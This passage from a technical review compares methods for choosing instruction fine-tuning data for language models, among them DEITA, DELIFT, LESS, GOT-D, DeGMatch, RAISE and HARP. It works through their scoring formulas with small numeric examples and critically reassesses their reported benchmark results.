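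Combining scores can also weaken the effect of each one. When Cui and colleagues used DEITA to select 50,000 examples, the chosen set averaged 3.78 on DEITA's own quality scorer, slightly below the 3.85 of a random set. Presumably the complexity score and the distance rule outweighed the quality score.

### Examples that help with other examples

A hard example is only worth choosing if the model can learn something from it that applies elsewhere. One way to estimate this without any training is to put the example into the prompt as a demonstration and measure how much it helps the model with another example. Agarwal, Killamsetty and colleagues (2024), in *DELIFT*, define the usefulness of example j for example i as

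u(i, j) = log [ P(answer i | prompt i, example j) / P(answer i | prompt i) ]

In practice they use a related measure that is numerically more stable. They set negative values to zero and choose a set S that maximises the facility-location function

f(S) = Σ over i in the pool of max over j in S of u(i, j)

This is the function that Zhao and colleagues tried, with usefulness in place of similarity and the whole pool in place of a small target set, so the greedy algorithm's 63% guarantee applies here too. The table shows how useful three candidates might be for four examples:

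| Candidate | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The greedy algorithm takes A first. Adding B would then raise only example 3, from 0.1 to 0.2, for a gain of 0.1. Adding C would raise example 3 to 0.5 and example 4 to 0.6, for a gain of 1.0, so the algorithm takes C next.

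Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-72B on 30% of the Mix-Instruct dataset, chosen with their method. The model scored 52.8 on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. It scored 44.5 when trained on a random 30% and 48.2 when the same greedy procedure used ordinary embedding similarities, so both the procedure and the usefulness measure seem to help. It scored 65.5 when trained on the full dataset. Agarwal and colleagues claim their method can remove up to 70% of the data without loss, which fits their results on another dataset, P3 (35.6 against 35.9), much better than it fits the Mix-Instruct results.

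The method compares every example with every other, or 2.7 billion pairs for a pool the size of Alpaca. Han and Huang instead test each candidate on only a few related examples. They find the candidate's nearest neighbours, divide them into clusters and take the most complex example from each cluster. The candidate's score is the average drop in IFD on these examples when the candidate serves as a demonstration, with more weight on examples less similar to it. A distance rule then removes near-copies.

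They selected 10% of two datasets, trained two models on each selection and had GPT-4.1-mini compare the results with models trained on the full data. The winning score is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses. Their selections scored between 1.17 and 1.31, but IFD scored within 0.02 of them in all four cases. The main comparisons include no random subset, so it is unclear how much of the gain over full data came from careful selection.

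The top tenth by usefulness and the top tenth by IFD shared 10% of their examples on Alpaca-GPT4 and 14% on WizardLM. Two unrelated rankings would share about 10%, so the hardest examples were only slightly more likely than others, if at all, to be among the most useful. Across the full datasets, the two rankings had positive correlations of 0.39 and 0.26, although the paper's abstract calls the relation negative.

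The wrong multiplication should do worse on this test than on IFD, because seeing it is unlikely to make correct arithmetic more probable. It could still gain some score by showing the expected format. If many answers in the pool contain the same error, they will help to predict one another, because both methods treat the pool's answers as correct.

### Answer divergence

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, leave the pool's answer out of the score altogether. The model writes five answers to each prompt at a high temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random. The method turns each answer into an embedding of length 1 and computes

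spread D = 1 − |average embedding|²

shape I = 1 − (share of the variation along its main direction)

score = 0.6 D + 0.4 I

Five identical answers score zero. If three answers share one embedding and the other two share another at right angles to it, D is 0.48 and I is 0, because all the variation lies along one line. The score is 0.29. If all five embeddings are at right angles to one another, D is 0.80, I is 0.75 and the score is 0.78. The method therefore gives higher scores to prompts whose answers vary in many directions. To keep the topics varied, it sorts the prompts into 1,000 clusters and takes the highest-scoring prompts from each, in proportion to the cluster's size.

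Li, Wang and colleagues compared selection methods with a budget of 10,000 examples, using three pools of 52,000 to 100,000 examples and two models, and averaged each result over five random seeds. Their method had the best average score across six benchmarks for all six combinations of pool and model. For Llama 3 8B and Alpaca-GPT4, it scored 50.9, against 46.1 for random selection, 47.2 for the full pool and 49.4 for the best competing method, a version of IFD that uses a small model to score the data. The benchmarks have fixed answers or automatic tests, so a judge's preference for longer answers cannot explain the gain.

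The method is sensitive to its settings. It scored 43.8 with D alone and 43.9 with I alone, both worse than random choice. Changing the number of clusters to 500 or 2,000 lowered the score to about 46, level with random choice. The same settings worked in all six main comparisons, but they may not work for a very different pool.

This score can't detect the wrong answer, because the versions with 408 and 418 have the same prompt and therefore get the same number. That is better than favouring the error, but another filter is still needed to remove it.

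### Concept coverage on a larger pool

H-MSAE, a method from Cui and colleagues, selects 50,000 examples from the 939,000 in Tulu 3, an open collection of fine-tuning data. It replaces InsTag's written tags with features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild an embedding from a few of its many features. Each feature tends to stand for a recognisable concept, and each example activates at most 64 of the 16,384 features.

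The method values a set by raising each concept's total activation to the power 0.85 and adding up the results. A second equally strong example of a concept adds 80% as much as the first, and a tenth still adds 61%, so the penalty for repetition is mild. An active concept also counts towards the broader concepts above it. The method gives more weight to examples that DEITA's quality scorer rates highly. This scorer favours short examples, so the method uses length quotas to shift the selection back towards longer ones.

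Cui and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3 and averaged the results, giving half the weight to six benchmarks and half to three chat tests with a language model as judge. Single training runs gave these averages:

| Training data | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 50,000 | 43.3 | 55.5 | 57.3 |
| DEITA 50,000 | 44.1 | 55.2 | 57.7 |
| InsTag 50,000 | 43.8 | 57.1 | 58.8 |
| IFD 50,000 | 44.3 | 56.6 | 60.2 |
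| H-MSAE 50,000 | 46.3 | 58.2 | 61.6 |
| All 939,000 | 44.7 | 57.2 | 56.5 |

They then repeated the comparison between H-MSAE and its closest competitor, a tag-based method called MIG, with three training seeds. H-MSAE was ahead by 1.1, 1.6 and 0.6 points at the three model sizes, with standard deviations between 0.1 and 0.4. At 8B, its whole advantage came from the chat tests, and MIG was slightly ahead on the benchmarks. On the 1.7B model, H-MSAE's results improved up to 50,000 examples, fifty times the size of the LIMA dataset, and then levelled off.

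Another three-seed experiment on the 4B model measured how much quality scoring and concept coverage each contribute. With the same length quotas for every method, random selection scored 56.6, selection by quality alone scored 58.1, and the full method scored 58.9. Quality scoring accounts for about two thirds of the gain over random selection, and concept coverage accounts for the rest.

H-MSAE does not outperform the full pool on every model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the full pool scored 53.6 and H-MSAE 51.8, with a difference of eleven points on GSM8K. On Mistral 7B, H-MSAE led by 51.3 to 49.9, but the model trained on the full pool scored only 35 on ARC, a multiple-choice science test on which the random subset reached 76. That low score looks more like a fault in the answer format or the training run than a lack of knowledge. On the other five benchmarks, the full pool led H-MSAE on Mistral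 by an average of eight points.

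## Selecting data by its relevance to a target task

The scores in the previous section don't depend on the task the model is meant for. Someone with a target set, a small sample of that task, can instead look for the examples in the pool that will help most with it. Target sets are usually too small to train on directly. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on only the target examples for three benchmarks, and on two of them it scored lower than it did without fine-tuning.

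### Shared words and similar embeddings

Counting the words that a candidate and a target example share takes less compute than any other way of comparing them. BM25, a ranking formula from search engines, adds up a weight for each shared word. Rare words weigh more than common ones, and repeats of a word add less and less. The formula also lowers the scores of long texts, which would otherwise rank higher just because they contain more words. BM25 doesn't distinguish between different meanings of the same word. If the target question is "Why does my router keep losing its connection?", BM25 ranks a question about a woodworking router above one about unstable home Wi-Fi.

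Embeddings handle this case better. The usual score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The embeddings can come from a separate sentence encoder or from the language model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. RDS uses the hidden state at the last token. Its 2025 successor, RDS+, uses a weighted average of the hidden states at all tokens.

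Two texts can be similar without teaching the same skill. Xia and colleagues compared selection methods on a target example that asks a question in Bengali about a given passage. BM25 and RDS both chose other Bengali texts, one from a task of filling in missing words and one from hate-speech detection. The method Xia and colleagues developed chose an English example that also asked a question about a passage.

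Embeddings also contain a lot of repeated information. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) reduces this with techniques such as whitening, which rescales embeddings so that a few directions common to most texts no longer dominate the similarities. A 16-billion-parameter model trained on the 3.5% of examples its method chose from a pool of two million outperformed the same model trained on the full pool by an average of 0.71% on four benchmarks.

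### How one training step changes the target loss

Gradients make it possible to estimate whether training on a candidate would lower the loss on the target set. Write L for the target loss, ℓ(x) for the loss on candidate x, and θ for the model's parameters. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η gives

θ′ = θ − η ∇ℓ(x)

If the step is small, the target loss changes almost linearly, so the change is roughly its gradient times the movement:

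L(θ′) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L · (θ′ − θ) = L(θ) − η ∇L · ∇ℓ(x)

The target loss therefore falls by about the learning rate times the inner product of the two gradients. The same derivation works for preference pairs if ℓ is the DPO loss.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, a and b, and the target loss is ½(a² + b²). At a = 2 and b = 1, the loss is 2.5 and its gradient is (2, 1). Candidate A has the gradient (1, 2), so its inner product with the target gradient is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. With a learning rate of 0.01, the predicted fall in loss is 0.04. Training on A moves the parameters to (1.99, 0.98), where the loss is 2.460, so the prediction is almost exact. Candidate B has the gradient (−1, 1) and an inner product of −1. Training on B raises the target loss to 2.510, though B may be a good example of some other task.

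### The steps of LESS

Xia and colleagues turned this estimate into a selection method called LESS, short for low-rank gradient similarity search. Gradients depend on the model's parameters, which change during training in a way that depends on the selected data. LESS deals with this dependence through a warm-up that trains the model on a random 5% of the pool for four passes. It saves a checkpoint (a copy of the model) after each pass and computes gradients at all four. The warm-up uses LoRA, a technique that freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. For Llama-2-7B, these matrices contain 135 million parameters, about 2% of the size of the model.

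Without the warm-up, selecting with gradients from the original Llama-2-7B was barely better than random selection, with an average of 46.2 on three benchmarks compared with 46.0. The average was 49.3 with the 5% warm-up and 50.5 with a warm-up on the whole pool. Zhao and colleagues, who also select by gradients, found that a warm-up on only 0.5% of the pool gave worse results than random selection, even with their penalty for redundancy.

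The next step adjusts for Adam, the optimiser that most people use to train language models. Adam smooths each parameter's gradient over recent steps and divides it by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. This can turn a harmful example into a helpful one. If we ignore the smoothing and the typical size is 4 for a and 1 for b, candidate B's gradient of (−1, 1) becomes an update of (−0.25, 1), and its inner product with the target gradient is now +0.5. LESS therefore uses the Adam update for each candidate and the ordinary gradient for the target examples. With a full warm-up, this raised the average only slightly, from 49.7 with plain gradients to 50.5 with Adam updates.

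Storing 135 million numbers for every example at every checkpoint would take far too much space, so LESS multiplies each gradient by a random matrix of +1s and −1s that reduces it to 8,192 numbers. Random projections of this kind approximately preserve inner products, a result known as the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. For a pool of 270,000 examples, the compressed gradients took up 17.7 gigabytes. Computing a gradient for every candidate takes a lot of compute, but the stored gradients do not depend on the target set, so they can be reused for many tasks.

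Finally, LESS scores each candidate x:

score(x) = max over subtasks j of Σ over checkpoints i of η_i × cos(target gradient for j, Adam update for x)

Here η_i is the average learning rate during pass i. The subtasks are divisions of the target set, such as the languages in a multilingual benchmark, and LESS averages the target gradients within each. A candidate needs to match only one subtask to score highly. LESS trains on the highest-scoring 5% of the pool.

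### Why short answers score too high

LESS uses the cosine, even though the derivation gives the inner product, because the inner product favors short answers. An answer's gradient is the average of its token gradients, which point in different directions and partly cancel, and they cancel more in longer answers. If the token gradients were independent and each had length 1, their average would have a length of about 0.5 for a 4-token answer and about 0.1 for a 100-token answer. At the same angle to the target gradient, the inner product would then give the 4-token answer about five times the score.

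In the two-parameter model, suppose candidate C is a very short answer with the gradient (8, −6). Its inner product with (2, 1) is 10, compared with 4 for candidate A, even though C's gradient points mostly in another direction. Cosine similarity divides by the gradients' lengths, so A ranks first, with 0.80 to C's 0.45. Xia and colleagues report that selecting by inner product strongly favours short answers and produces markedly worse models.

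Normalising gradients to compute the cosine also discards their length, which carries some useful information. A gradient can be short because the model already predicts the answer well and has little left to learn from that example.

### LESS against cheaper methods

The original experiments drew on a pool of 270,000 examples from four public datasets. TydiQA asks questions about passages in several languages, and BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. These were the scores for Llama-2-7B:

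| Training data | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 46.4 | 38.3 |
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| BM25 5% | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
| RDS 5% | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| LESS 5% | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| Full pool | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

BM25 did about as well as random selection or slightly better, and RDS did worse. LESS beat random selection on every benchmark with all three models in the study, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat the full pool in five of the nine cases. For the two stronger models, though, training on LESS's selection gave slightly lower MMLU scores than the models had before fine-tuning, so it may have been best not to fine-tune for that task at all. Training on the full pool also scored 30.5 on GSM8K, against 21.0 for LESS's selection, because the pool contained many worked mathematics problems and a 5% budget left most of them out.

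Later work has made the case for gradients less clear. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) separated how a method represents examples from how it chooses among them. They trained Llama-2-7B on between 500 and 10,000 examples from another pool, Tulu V2. When all methods used the same selection rule, LESS's gradients gave the best results on three of five tasks, and RDS+ was best on GSM8K. With the newer Dolci Instruct pool, RDS+ and a simple sentence encoder matched or beat LESS on test scores.

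LESS's original rule of selecting the highest-scoring candidates was also a weakness, because it could neglect some target examples. Suppose a target set has one geometry question and one law question. If hundreds of candidates score 0.9 against the geometry question and the best match for the law question scores 0.6, the rule selects only geometry candidates. Nayak and colleagues got better results at small budgets with a round-robin rule, which goes through the target examples in turn and selects the closest remaining candidate for each.

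### Filling gaps in what the model knows

Examples that resemble the target task may still be a poor choice if the model has already seen plenty of similar text. Kang, Just and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Get More for Less* with a model pretrained on 99% cat examples and 1% dog examples, and a target task that is half cats and half dogs. Matching the target would mean selecting equal numbers of both, but more cat examples would add little.

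Kang and colleagues treat a lightly fine-tuned model as if it had learned from a mixture of the two datasets:

effective data = λ × (selected data) + (1 − λ) × (pretraining data)

If λ, the weight of fine-tuning, is 0.1, selecting data that is half dogs raises the share of dogs in the mixture from 1% to 5.9%. Selecting only dogs raises it to 10.9%, about twice the increase for the same budget. The argument requires a small λ. If λ were 0.8, selecting only dogs would raise their share to about 80%, well past the target.

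Kang and colleagues' method, GOT-D, uses optimal transport to measure the distance between the pool and the target set. This distance is the least total cost of moving the points of one distribution onto those of the other. GOT-D then computes how the distance would change if each candidate had slightly more weight in the pool, and selects the candidates that would reduce it fastest. The pool has to resemble the pretraining data because the calculation uses it in their place. Kang and colleagues warn that the method does not suit tasks far outside what the model saw in pretraining, such as programming for a model trained only on English literature.

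The clearest result comes from an attempt to make GPT-2 less toxic. Kang and colleagues selected training data from web text like that used to train GPT-2, with 2,500 clean passages as the target set. They then gave each model toxic prompts and generated 25 continuations per prompt. The original model produced at least one toxic continuation for 67% of the prompts. After training on 20,000 passages, the figure was 28% with GOT-D, 58% with random selection and 63% with DSIR, which matches the target's distribution of words and short phrases. Most web text is already clean, so the passages DSIR chose to match clean text probably added little new. Average accuracy on other tasks fell slightly with GOT-D, from 42.2% to 40.8%.

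In tests with BERT, a small model for classifying text, the advantage was much smaller. GOT-D averaged 83.8 on eight specialised tasks, compared with 83.0 for DSIR and 82.7 for a model with no extra training. On the general GLUE benchmark, GOT-D led DSIR by 0.2 points. In all these experiments the selected data were unlabelled text, and the BERT models then had further task-specific training. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about selecting prompts and answers for SFT.

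Gradient scores partly account for what a model has already learned. If the target set contains cats and dogs and the model already handles cats well, the cat examples have small gradients, so the average target gradient comes mostly from the dog examples. GOT-D needs no gradients from the model, but it has to estimate what the model has learned from a guess about its pretraining data.

### Datasets that repeat one another

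The gradient score rates each candidate separately, so two copies of the same example both get full credit. The problem is more expensive when a developer is buying whole datasets and can see only a small sample of each in advance. Zeng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training*, address it with kernel mean matching, which looks for a weighted combination of the datasets' average gradients that reproduces the target gradient:

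minimise |Σ w_i g_i − λ g_target|² subject to Σ |w_i| ≤ k

Here g_i is the average gradient of dataset i, w_i is its weight, and λ sets the scale of the target. Expanding the square gives terms that reward each dataset's inner product with the target and terms that penalize pairs of datasets with similar gradients. The objective is close to the one Zhao and colleagues used for single examples, except that weights can take any value. Datasets with negative weights are expected to harm the target task.

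In Zeng and colleagues' example, the target gradient is (1, 1), datasets 1 and 2 both have the gradient (1, 0.1), and dataset 3 has (0, 1). Their inner products with the target are 1.1, 1.1 and 1.0, so picking the top two selects the identical datasets. No combination of those two matches the target, because its second coordinate is always a tenth of its first. Weights of 1, 0 and 0.9 on the three datasets reproduce the target exactly, as do weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. In every exact solution with no negative weights, dataset 3 and one of the identical datasets have the two highest weights.

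The gains in supervised fine-tuning were tiny. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Danish plus a selection from 25 other languages. Their best scores across five budgets were 46.11 when they ranked languages by the plain gradient score, 46.21 with kernel mean matching and 46.15 with randomly chosen languages. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems in Thai, the best scores were 39.2 with ranking, 41.6 with kernel mean matching and 38.4 with random choice. That test has 250 questions, so kernel mean matching's gain over ranking is six more correct answers.

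A test of instruction following by Zeng and colleagues gave somewhat better evidence. They scored seven datasets with a 1-billion-parameter model and used the results to train four models of up to 70 billion parameters. Kernel mean matching improved all four by 0.4 to 2.0 points. In another experiment, the advantage disappeared when the target examples made up only a tenth of the training mixture.

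### Long reasoning answers

Reasoning models learn from solutions that can run to thousands of tokens. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DeGMatch*, found that the gradients of such solutions are hard to tell apart. In five sets of mathematics candidates, 50 directions accounted for 87% to 89% of the variation between gradients. Ranking the candidates against different target sets therefore gave much the same order.

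For example, suppose the target gradient is (10, 1) and two candidates have gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosines with the target are 1.00 and 0.98, even though the second candidate has the wrong sign in the only coordinate where the two differ. Removing the shared first coordinate changes the cosines to 1 and −1.

DeGMatch starts with embeddings of the problems, without their solutions. Each of 50 target problems takes its closest remaining candidate in turn, until the shortlist is three times the size of the budget. The method then computes a compressed gradient for every candidate on the list, subtracts their average and removes the main directions of variation. It makes the same changes to the target gradients. The final score is

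score(x) = (average cosine with the closest target gradients) × (length of x's gradient within the space spanned by the target gradients)

The second factor restores some of the information about size that LESS discards, which could also bring back the bias towards short answers. DeGMatch's selections had about 18% fewer tokens than random ones for two smaller Qwen models, but 44% more for the main model.

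Lee and colleagues selected 10,000 solutions from 93,000 to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and averaged the results on eight mathematics benchmarks:

| Selection | Average score | Tokens per pass (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 55.0 | 60 |
| LESS | 57.0 | 71 |
| RDS+ | 58.2 | 85 |
| Longest solutions | 58.7 | 142 |
| DeGMatch | 60.7 | 87 |
| Full pool | 58.8 | 561 |

Choosing the longest solutions, which requires no target set, beat LESS, RDS+ and two other targeted methods. It also used more tokens than any other selection of 10,000 solutions, so it would compare less well under a token budget. DeGMatch and the other targeted methods had one advantage in this comparison, because they could select different data for each benchmark, while random and length selection had to use a single set for all eight.

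In a smaller experiment with 3,000 solutions, Lee and colleagues added the parts of the method one by one. Random selection averaged 41.4 on four benchmarks, and the embedding shortlist alone reached 43.6. Ranking by plain gradients raised the average to 44.9, removing the shared directions raised it to 45.9, and adding gradient length raised it to 46.5. The embedding shortlist, which takes little compute, provided 2.2 of the 5.1 points gained, and removing the shared directions, the step the method is named after, provided about one.

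DeGMatch's lead was less consistent in other subjects. On a set of physics and chemistry problems, a model fine-tuned on 5,000 solutions chosen by DeGMatch scored 51.8, compared with 45.8 for random selection and 51.6 for RDS+. On competitive programming problems, a model fine-tuned on 3,000 solutions chosen by DeGMatch scored 17.4, compared with 15.5 for random selection and 21.1 for the full pool.

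### Errors from the one-step estimate and the target set

The gradient score describes one small step, but fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps. In the two-parameter model, the estimated fall in target loss after 100 steps in candidate A's direction is 4, which is impossible because the loss starts at 2.5. The actual fall is 1.5. After 200 steps the loss is 4.5, higher than at the start, because the parameters have gone past the minimum. LESS reduces this error by computing gradients at several checkpoints during training, and its average score was 1.5 points higher with four checkpoints than with one.

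Zeng and colleagues tested the estimate by fine-tuning a model on Danish with each of the 56 possible sets of three languages out of eight, then comparing the resulting loss on Danish text with the predictions. The rank correlation was −0.17 for the one-step gradient score, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Replacing the gradient with the total change in the model's parameters after fine-tuning on each language raised the correlation to 0.18, or to 0.40 with the penalty for redundancy. Even then, only four of the ten sets with the highest predicted value were among the ten that helped most.

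A method that correctly predicts the loss may not identify the best data for the task. Nayak and colleagues sorted a pool into ten groups by distance from the target set and trained a model on 500 examples from each. When they measured distance with LESS's gradients, closer groups reliably gave a lower loss on the target examples. But on four of the five tasks, the closest group measured with a sentence encoder gave better test scores than the closest group measured with LESS, despite a much higher loss.

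The target set is another source of error. For TydiQA, Xia and colleagues used nine examples, one for each language. If the only Bengali question is about football, its gradient reflects both football and answering questions in Bengali, so LESS may select football texts that don't help with other Bengali questions. Taking the best score across all nine languages makes such accidental matches more likely to be selected.

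Nayak and colleagues bound the test loss by the sum of the distance between the selected data and the target set, the distance between the target set and the test data, and terms for training error and sample size. Better selection can reduce the first distance, but it can't make the target set more representative of the test data. The proof assumes a type of loss function that language models do not use, so the bound is best read as an explanation of where errors come from.

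Using the same target examples for several purposes increases the risk of overfitting. Xia and colleagues used theirs to select the training data, to choose the best checkpoint of the final model, and as demonstrations in the test prompts. They acknowledge that this could bias the results but say it did not affect the comparison between methods. Using separate examples to select the data and choose the checkpoint would be safer, but that isn't possible with only one example per language.

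## Selection rules learned from trial training runs

Gradient scores often poorly predict how training on an example will change a model. Researchers can instead train models on trial subsets, test them and adjust the selection rule to fit the results. A rule learned this way can capture effects that no fixed formula includes. But each trial takes computing time, so researchers keep the trials few, short or small.

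### Adding one cluster at a time

Jha and colleagues train an agent to pick from 64 clusters of similar examples. The state is the set of clusters chosen so far, an action adds another cluster, and an episode ends when the set reaches the budget. A 5% budget allows about three clusters. Because the budget counts clusters, the share of the data selected depends on the sizes of the chosen clusters.

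After each action, a proxy model called MobileLLM-600M trains on 64 examples from every cluster in the set. The reward is f(new loss) − f(old loss), where the losses come from a sample of validation data and f(L) = 5 − 2 ln(2L). The constants cancel, which leaves

reward = 2 ln(old loss / new loss)

If the second cluster lowers the loss from 0.80 to 0.60, the reward is 0.58. If the third lowers it to 0.50, the reward is 0.36. The two rewards add up to 0.94, the same as the reward for lowering the loss directly from 0.80 to 0.50. An agent that maximises the total can therefore learn to add a cluster whose benefit only appears later, and find combinations like the two maintenance examples, which the greedy algorithm misses.

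Jha and colleagues tried several ways to learn from these rewards. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the total future reward from adding each remaining cluster and usually picks the cluster with the highest estimate. PPO, the algorithm used in RLHF, directly adjusts the probability of each choice. Variants initialize PPO using the performance of single clusters ("warm start"), add a bonus for trying new combinations (RND), or train a DQN partly on predicted rewards (DynaDQN).

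CLIMB-Disc, the adaptation of CLIMB mentioned earlier, compares whole sets rather than building one step by step. In each of 50 rounds, a small network ranks 128 untried sets, the proxy tests the top 32, and the network retrains on the results. Jha and colleagues describe this as a form of Bayesian search.

### Seven learned variants on four datasets

The final model was MobileLLM-1.5B. ANLI asks whether one statement follows from another, GooglePlay contains the app reviews, and the scores are accuracies on held-out tests:

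| Training data | ANLI | GooglePlay | MetaHate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 64.8 | 68.1 | 83.2 | 49.4 |
| Random 5% | 54.2 | 58.3 | 72.6 | 40.9 |
| Highest proxy loss | 57.4 | 21.9 | 84.0 | 37.3 |
| Random search | 55.6 | 59.3 | 72.6 | 43.7 |
| DQN | 57.6 | 65.6 | 69.4 | 44.3 |
| DQN + RND | 35.3 | 63.8 | 70.9 | 44.2 |
| PPO | 54.2 | 62.3 | 60.9 | 44.8 |
| PPO + warm start | 56.2 | 60.2 | 88.0 | 44.2 |
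| PPO + RND | 55.8 | 56.5 | 59.5 | 45.7 |
| DynaDQN | 53.0 | 61.9 | 50.5 | 45.1 |
| CLIMB-Disc | 53.8 | 68.4 | 94.0 | 41.7 |

Jha and colleagues' table contradicts their claim that their learned policies consistently beat random selection and simple rules. On MetaHate, five of the seven learned variants did worse than a random 5% sample. On ANLI, the best variant beat selecting the examples with the highest proxy loss by 0.2 points, or about six of the 3,200 test questions.

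The best variant also differs for almost every dataset. Taking the highest learned score for each dataset gives an average of 66.4, the same as for the full pool, but this requires seeing the test scores first. All seven variants average 57.4, compared with 56.5 for a random 5%. Random search, which tries random sets of clusters and keeps the one with the highest reward, averages 57.8. This suggests that the reward is informative, but that most of the learned agents used it no better than random search.

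CLIMB-Disc has the highest average of any variant, at 64.5, mostly because of its score on MetaHate. That dataset has only two labels, and a model can get high overall accuracy by favouring the more common one. Separate scores for each label would make the result easier to interpret.

CLIMB-Disc's result on GooglePlay depends on the settings. Jha and colleagues tried 18 configurations, which scored from 46.2 to 68.4. Only the best one beat the full pool, and the second best scored 65.6. The best configuration used one sixteenth of the data, slightly more than 5%, and its reward was based on accuracy, which takes much longer to compute than loss.

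Selection and training together took less than half as long as training on the full pool, but that figure excludes these searches for good settings. Two complete attempts would use up almost all of the time saved. With a smaller proxy and a budget of one thirty-second of the pool, the DQN agents took longer than random selection and did no better. At budgets of one sixteenth and one eighth, they beat random selection but needed about an extra hour of training.

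### Selecting again at every training step

The examples a model needs early in training may not be the ones it needs later. Lv, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RAISE*, train a small network to score the whole pool again before every update. Its input for each example is 39 numbers:

- the model's current validation performance and how far training has progressed (2)
- the lengths of the prompt and answer, and the answer's log-probability with and without the prompt (4)
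- a compressed embedding of the example (32)
- how many times training has already used the example (1)

The program sorts the pool into clusters and takes the highest-scoring examples from each to form the next batch. The reward is the drop in validation loss after the model trains on that batch. Each round is a complete short fine-tuning run, after which PPO adjusts the scoring network. The main experiments used 20 rounds.

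Lv and colleagues used the Alpaca pool and averaged accuracy on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests:

| Model | No fine-tuning | Full pool | Random 1% | RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.3 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7 | 54.3 | 54.2 | 55.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 62.2 | 63.7 | 63.9 | 64.8 |

RAISE came first on all three models, but training on a random 1% of the pool did about as well as training on all of it, so better selection could add little. RAISE could also draw on more data than the fixed 1% subsets, which had about 520 examples that the models saw three times. It made the same number of updates but could choose new examples for each one, so it could use up to 1,560 different examples.

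A second experiment, with Llama 3.1 8B and the better-quality Tulu 3 data, left more room for improvement. Training on the full pool gave an average score of 61.5 on four benchmarks. With a 5% budget, RAISE averaged 62.8, LESS 62.0 and random selection 59.9. With a 1% budget, RAISE averaged 59.7. Most of RAISE's lead over random selection at 5% came from GSM8K, where it scored 58.8 and random selection scored 49.7.

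When Lv and colleagues used GSM8K questions for validation, RAISE picked Alpaca examples with long worked solutions, such as inverting a matrix or solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. It drew early batches from all over the pool and late ones from a few dense regions. Removing the two inputs that track the model's progress hurt the results more than removing any other group of inputs, which supports the idea that the best data change during training.

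Lv and colleagues estimate that learning the rule takes a total of 1.9 times as much compute as training on the full pool, assuming 30 rounds at a 5% budget. The same formula gives about 0.6 times for 20 rounds at 1%, which is less than full training but about 60 times the compute needed to train on a random 1%. The learned rule is therefore easier to justify if the selected data will be used for many models.

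### Testing regions of the pool

*HARP* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), short for Hierarchical Active Region Pruning, runs its trials on a few representative parts of the pool. It groups similar examples into large regions called nodes and divides each node into "leaves" of up to 1,024 examples. It then fine-tunes the model on up to three leaves per node, for one pass each, and records how the model's accuracy changes in every subject of a validation set.

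HARP estimates the effect of each untested leaf from the tested leaves in the same node. Suppose two tested leaves raised mathematics accuracy by 6 and 2 points, and an untested leaf has similarity weights of 0.75 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Its initial estimate is 5 points. HARP then moves this estimate towards the average effect of all tested leaves, because an estimate based on a few noisy trials is probably too extreme. If that average is 1 point and the initial estimate gets a weight of 0.8, the adjusted estimate is 4.2 points.

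The next step is to combine leaves. The effects below are invented:

| Leaf | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| A | +6 | −1 |
| B | +5 | −1 |
| C | −1 | +4 |

HARP-C, the cautious version, counts only the largest gain in each subject but subtracts every loss. It takes A, worth 5 points in total, and then C, which raises the total to 8. It stops there because adding B would earn no further credit in mathematics and would lose a point in science. HARP-E adds up all gains and losses, so it takes all three, for a predicted total of 12. Gains in the same subject usually overlap in part, but HARP-C treats them as complete duplicates and HARP-E treats them as entirely separate.

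Wang and colleagues tested both versions with three base models, three pools and four benchmarks, and averaged every result over three seeds. HARP-C scored 64.2 on average and HARP-E 63.5. Random selection scored 56.7, the full pool 54.7 and LESS 51.6. The best competing method was NICE, at 59.3. NICE, published in 2025, extends gradient scores to measures that have no gradient, such as accuracy.

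Nearly all of HARP's lead came from one pool, Self-Instruct, which contains noisy machine-generated examples. HARP-C averaged 59.7 there, while NICE averaged about 44. On WizardLM, both versions of HARP scored 67.1 and NICE scored 66.4. On Tulu 3, NICE led slightly, with 67.3 to HARP-E's 67.1.

With the Self-Instruct pool, it seems to have been best to train on very little data. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 75.2 on GSM8K without fine-tuning, 76.2 after training on HARP-C's selection, and 16.8 after training on NICE's. HARP-C mostly avoided making the model worse, which it could do because it treats the budget of 10,000 examples as a maximum. It used an average of 1,087, while the competing methods had to use all 10,000. Wang and colleagues did not test random subsets of about 1,000 examples, so it is unclear how much of HARP-C's advantage came from choosing better examples and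 how much from using fewer.

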